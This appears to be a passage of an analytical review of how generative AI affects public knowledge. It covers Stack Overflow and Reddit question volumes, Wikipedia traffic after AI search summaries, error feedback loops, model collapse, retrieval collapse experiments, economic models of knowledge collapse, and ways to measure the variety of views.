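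The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the uncertainty range excluded a fall of more than 3.4%. There were too few AI-written posts to hide a fall as large as the one an earlier Reddit study had reported.

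Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its effect had to be zero. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but before the release they had already been falling by about 18% a year.

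This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages for Stack Overflow, since comparing it with other websites can't remove the effect of anything that happened only on Stack Overflow. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT had no effect on the site. Programmers took up chatbots early, and the kinds of question they post have changed as one would expect if chatbots were answering the easy ones.

### Were the lost questions worth having?

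If the missing questions were duplicates, the public has lost little. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied this with more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. They used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from about 15% to 54%.

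These are shares, so they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions would have fallen too, because 54% of the smaller total would be less than 15% of the original one.

Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in easy questions is almost entirely in subjects that already had plenty of material on the site, but their estimates don't clearly support this. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points in well-covered subjects and by 0.11 in thinly covered ones. The second figure is not statistically significant, but that may be because the thinly covered subjects have so few questions. If the conclusion were right, it would be reassuring, because someone with a basic question about a popular tool can probably find an old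 answer.

The difference matters because an easy question can be valuable if nobody has asked it before. When a new version of a program breaks an old command, the first person to post about it may save thousands of others an afternoon.

Votes give another rough sign of quality. If mainly poor questions had disappeared, the average score of the rest should have risen. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) reports that scores did rise for questions about the programming language Python compared with those about R, while a smaller share of the Python questions got resolved. But del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found no significant change in voting, which suggests that good questions disappeared along with bad ones. Votes also measure what the site's readers like, and a duplicate question about a common problem can be popular.

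### Visits to Wikipedia and other sources

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. Gizmodo reports that the decline emerged only after the foundation noticed a surge of apparently human visitors from Brazil, who were mostly bots, and changed how it separates bots from people. Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, so a modest error in sorting them could change the human total by several per cent.

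*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, by comparing about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. Google showed the summaries to all American users from May 2024 but did not introduce them by default in the European Union until 2025. Average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article (15.7%) and from 624 to 557 per German article (10.8%). English visits were therefore 94.5% (0.843/0.892) of what they would have been had they followed the German trend, an estimated loss of 5.45%, or about 100 million visits a month. A similar comparison with French articles gave a loss of 4.82%.

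About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 14%. But the summaries also reached other countries later in 2024. The design can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of anything else that affected English-language readers more than German-language ones after May 2024, such as faster growth in chatbot use.

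Some other sites may lose more than Wikipedia, while others may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week experiment with 1,000 people in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. They also cite a study that found an increase in comments on Reddit, which AI Overviews often link to. Ibrahim and Zaki put that increase at 12%, with no detectable change in the number of posts.

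Readers who get a correct answer from a summary lose nothing by skipping the article, but harm would follow later if fewer visits meant fewer people writing and correcting articles. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that didn't. Views of the similar articles fell more, but the evidence of a drop in editing was weaker. Newsrooms depend more directly on visits because they sell advertising and subscriptions. Publishers say that summaries take their readers, but no study yet appears to have examined whether lost visits lead to fewer reporters or less accurate coverage.

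### Measuring knowledge instead of activity

Researchers could turn these counts into evidence about public knowledge by checking a random sample of statements every year. Dolezal and colleagues ran a similar check once, but it was too small to detect gradual change. A team would need to check about 8,100 statements in each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false statements from 5% to 6%. It should choose pages in proportion to how many people read them, so that an error in a popular medical article counts more than an error on an abandoned blog.

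Fact-checkers' published work can't replace such a sample, because they choose claims that seem important or suspicious. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 articles by Full Fact, the British charity, that raised the possibility of AI involvement, but only 33 of them established it beyond doubt. As with retractions, a rise in such a count could also mean that people had looked harder.

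Researchers could also measure how long errors last, including invented references in journals. This is easiest on Wikipedia, because its public edit history shows when someone added or removed each statement. Researchers could pick statements at random, find the false ones, and look up how long each had been there. They would have to include errors that nobody has corrected yet. If editors fix 60 of 100 errors within a year, after three months on average, then averaging only those 60 would give three months and leave out the 40 that remain.

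The share of errors that survive for a year avoids this problem, and it can also be used to calculate the correction rate r in the earlier model of errors. If 40% survive for twelve months, then (1 − r)¹² = 0.4, and r is about 7% a month. A fall in r from one year to the next would be a more direct warning of degradation than a rise in the amount of AI text.

Researchers could also count the independent sources that support a claim. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes cases, documented as early as 2009, in which the press copied invented information from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then cited the press as proof. If ten articles make a claim, but eight rewrite the same agency report and a ninth relies on Wikipedia, which cites that report, the claim has at most two independent sources. To measure change, researchers would have to trace a random sample of claims back to their origins every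 few years.

No organisation appears to publish a regular series for any of these three measures. Russell and colleagues have promised to keep adding new articles to a public website, but they plan to track AI use and whether newspapers disclose it. Common Crawl and Wikipedia's edit history already hold much of the material needed to calculate the accuracy and correction figures for past years, including those before ChatGPT.

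## Can errors and sameness build up as models learn from their own output?

Wikipedia and the press have sometimes cited each other for the same invented fact, and chatbots could create a similar circle. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a canal. A travel writer copies the year into an article, and a local history site copies it from her. The next version of the chatbot may learn the wrong year from those pages in training, or find them when it searches the web. It then repeats the wrong year and can now cite both pages as sources.

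In this loop, unlike in the earlier model of errors in the record, the chatbots' error rate depends on how many errors the record already contains.

### How much comes back

Let b(t) be the number of errors in round t, where a round is the time that published text takes to reach a model's answers. If a share a of the last round's errors returns and e new errors arrive, then

b(t+1) = a·b(t) + e.

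When a is below 1, the total settles at e/(1 − a), which is 2e if half the errors return and 10e if nine-tenths do. When a is exactly 1, the total grows by e every round, and when a is above 1, it grows faster each round. Small changes in a have a large effect when a is close to 1. For example, cutting a from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the eventual total, as would halving the number of new errors.

The build-up can also be slow. When a is 0.9, the total reaches about 65% of its eventual level after ten rounds. A round may last a year or more if an error can spread only through a new model, but only days if the chatbot searches the web.

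No study yet appears to have estimated *a* for chatbots in ordinary use. Invented references would be a good place to start, because software can search for their titles. Researchers could take those that first appeared in 2025 and count how many new papers and chatbot answers repeated them in 2026. The evidence from the few errors traced so far is mixed. Bixonimania got from chatbots' answers into a journal, but no real papers seemed to cite the 1,655 fake records on Zenodo.

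### A model of AI and society

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, separate the errors that people hold from the errors that AI systems produce. In slightly simplified notation, s is the average distortion in people's beliefs, q is the distortion in AI output, and

s(t+1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α·s(t) + μ(1 − κ)·q(t)]

q(t+1) = γ·q(t) + (1 − γ)·s(t).

People get a share μ (mu) of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors multiply by α (alpha) as people repeat and share them. Filters remove a share κ (kappa) of the AI's errors before anyone sees them, and people correct or forget a share δ (delta) of all errors. When the AI retrains, γ (gamma) is the weight on what it had learned before. Distortions die out if

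(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

and grow if the left-hand side is above 1, so it plays the same role as a in the simple formula.

Bos and Bosi conclude that the more people rely on AI, the more filtering society needs, but I don't think their equations support this. If errors would die out without AI, (1 − δ)α is below 1, and the left-hand side is then below 1 for every value of μ, even with no filtering. If errors would grow without AI, adding AI slows them down. For example, if α is 1.2 and δ is 10%, errors grow by 8% a round without AI. If AI supplies half of people's information, the left-hand side is 0.99 and errors slowly disappear.

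This happens because the AI in these equations only passes on society's errors. If it also added its own, distortions would settle above zero, as in the simple formula. The equations are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting.

| Quantity | How researchers could estimate it |
|---|---|
| Share of information from AI (μ) | Browser panels and surveys |
| Share of errors corrected or forgotten (δ) | Wikipedia's edit history, for that site |
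| Multiplication through sharing (α) | Count the copies that each uncorrected false claim produces |
| Share of AI errors filtered out (κ) | Compare answers with and without the filters, which requires a company's help |
| Weight on earlier learning (γ) | Companies' training records, which outsiders seldom see |

### Model collapse

The best-known worry about this loop is that the models themselves will degrade. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on text that its previous version had written, and the output degenerated, which they called model collapse. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, reproduces an example that begins with a passage about medieval church towers. The first version continued with more remarks about architecture, but by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

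*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. Rare facts and phrases drop out of a model's training text in the same way, and further training on the model's own output doesn't bring them back.

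But this assumes that developers throw away the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in many prominent papers, researchers delete all earlier data after each round, whereas developers keep human text and add to it. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. In the die example, someone who adds each new set of rolls to all the earlier ones never loses a face that came up at the start.

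Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the model's error on real text rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first version. This counts as collapse if the term means any lasting increase in error, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

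Later theoretical results also depend on which question researchers ask. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all real data with synthetic data makes collapse inevitable in a simple case, and argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results can both be right, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

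Leading models' scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply while the web has filled with AI text, so general collapse is not happening, at least not yet. Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare material seriously, and a test of law and medicine could miss it. Researchers could look for it by asking each new model the same questions about small languages or village history, with web search switched off.

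### Chatbots that retrieve their own output

A chatbot that searches the web can reuse its own output without any retraining. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing agency Graphite, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

1. They gave a model real web pages and asked it a question ten times, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are.
2. They had the model expand one or more of its answers into online articles.
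3. They put the articles among the sources and asked the question again.
4. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

The researchers counted a question as collapsed if all ten answers named the same people or things. For questions that didn't call for a list, every sampled pair of answers had to say the same thing. By this standard, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, where the original pages stayed available and a search tool chose which passages the model saw, 74% to 83% of questions still collapsed. When they added no AI-written articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

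The models cited their own articles more often than the number of articles would predict, and luck played a large part in which answers survived. When the question was about the best video games of all time, all ten of the first answers included *Half-Life*, but none of the final answers did.

These results show how a range of opinions can narrow, but not how factual errors build up, because the researchers left out questions with one correct answer. They also didn't add new human writing, which would probably slow the narrowing. Some feedback is possible, though. A detector classed 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026, and 42.7% of those it cited in June, as at least partly AI-written. The AI text on many of those pages may have come from other companies' models, so these figures aren't the share that ChatGPT wrote.

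### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Knowledge could also narrow because people change how they learn. In Peterson's model, each person learns either from the full range of knowledge or from an AI source that may be cheaper but covers only the most common part of it. The model treats public knowledge as an estimate built from the 100 most recent contributions. Peterson measures its distance from the truth on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI is no cheaper, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper.

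The limit of 100 contributions matters because it makes society forget everything older, much like the experiments that deleted a model's original data. Libraries and archives keep older work. Peterson also points out that people, unlike models, can choose to seek out rare knowledge if they realise it is valuable.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on the effort people put into learning. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of her patient. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. An AI system that gives good advice about the patient improves her decision today but removes most of her reason to do that work, so the profession learns less.

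General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. If X is its precision and E is everyone's total effort, then

X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λE(t))],

where Σ² is how much the world changes between periods and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds. Effort falls when the AI's advice improves. It also falls when X is low, because the model assumes that knowing about the patient is useless without general knowledge. A decline in knowledge can therefore cause a further decline.

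Whether general knowledge, X, can fall to zero depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises. If the burden of effort x is proportional to x^c, complete collapse is a stable outcome only when c is below 1.25, meaning that doubling effort multiplies the burden by less than about 2.4. When c is above 1.25, better AI can still lower general knowledge but can't eliminate it. When c is below 1.25 and the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

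Nobody seems to know whether c is above or below 1.25 for real learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) proposes research to measure how strongly effort responds. Pupils in the Chinese county spent 30% less time on homework after they started using AI, so the response can be large, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate c.

Other assumptions also make collapse more likely. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone as identical and assumes that generations don't overlap. In reality, some people learn for pleasure and older people teach younger ones, which could preserve general knowledge even after most people stop contributing. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, although AI systems have already proved new theorems. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI to add some, the worst outcome is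 a low level of general knowledge instead of none.

The speed of retraining may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a single AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, it treats beliefs it has just shaped as fresh evidence, and no way of weighting different groups' beliefs reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. Separate systems that each specialise in one subject do improve learning, even with fast updating.

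### How to measure variety

All these models predict a loss of variety, which researchers can measure in several ways. One is pairwise similarity. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and researchers average the similarity between all pairs of texts. They don't have to sort the texts into categories, but the result doesn't separate similarities of wording, subject and opinion.

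If researchers can sort answers into distinct views, they can calculate the entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i),

where p(i) is the share of people who hold view i. The effective number of views is exp(H). For ten equally common views, it is 10. If one view has 91% of people and nine others have 1% each, it is about 1.6. A simple count would give ten in both cases and miss the difference.

The result depends on how researchers define the categories. If they split support for lower taxes into three versions, the number of views rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Sample size also matters because a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of missing a view that 1% of the population holds.

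### Evidence from stories, answers and chat logs

The clearest evidence of sameness comes from writing experiments. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which access to AI-generated ideas raised the rated creativity of individual stories, which gave each writer a good reason to use AI, but made the stories more similar to one another. In other experiments they cite, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas, and AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of these studies covered single sessions or small samples, so they don't show whether a whole population's writing has changed.

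There is less evidence on whether people see a narrower range of views from chatbots than from web search. Melumad and Yun's comparison of AI summaries with web links comes closest, but it measured the variety in what readers wrote, not in what they saw. Chatbots don't yet give everyone the same answer. In one of Druck and Smith's experiments, only 22% of pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other before the feedback began. To compare chatbots and search directly, researchers could collect the answers and search results that many people get for the same questions, sort the views in them, and compare the effective number of views in each.

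Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for narrowing in real conversations. They suspect that chatbots learn people's beliefs and repeat them with apparent authority, which strengthens those beliefs before chatbots learn them again. In their model, a chatbot gives the beliefs of each of its N − 1 users a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's beliefs a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, the group never settles on the truth, because people keep mistaking their own opinions, repeated by the chatbot, for independent evidence.

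With 100 users, both weights need only be above 0.1. But a chatbot with more users presumably gives each one less weight. If the weights it gives users add up to 1, then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. That is plausible for medicine but less so for the quality of their local school.

To test the hypothesis, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, focused on those about morality, politics and religion, and measured how closely related they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three switches to a newer model version for which there were enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six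 measures of variety fell after new versions arrived, but only two of these falls were statistically significant.

A sudden turn on a known date is harder to attribute to a gradual change in who uses the site. But there are only three such dates, and a new version may change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they think. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The messages also record only what people typed, and someone who stops asking about religion may not have changed their mind about it.

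### Same words or same beliefs?

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, uses the term "belief homogenization" for a narrowing of the ideas that people express in public. But what people express can become more uniform while their beliefs stay as varied as before. Suppose 1,000 residents, half of whom support a new bypass, ask a chatbot to polish their letters about it. The letters may sound alike, but the residents are still evenly split. Researchers would have to ask people directly to find out whether their opinions had converged.

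Even a survey of opinions can miss some narrowing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) is about which subjects come to people's attention at all. If every chatbot discusses a town's bypass and none mentions its bus service, a poll about the bypass will find plenty of disagreement but won't reveal that the bus service is missing from the discussion. An open question about what the town needs might reveal it.

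Less variety can also be an improvement. If people used to believe three different dates for a treaty and now all know the right one, the effective number of views falls from as many as three to just one. Researchers should therefore report variety together with accuracy, and treat questions that have a known answer separately from those on which informed people disagree.

For questions with a known answer, the variety of wrong answers may be the most useful measure. Suppose 100 people in a survey give the wrong date for a treaty, with their answers spread evenly over five dates. Later, only 40 get it wrong, but they all give the same date. The public is better informed, but the effective number of wrong answers has fallen from five to one, which suggests the remaining errors come from a common source.
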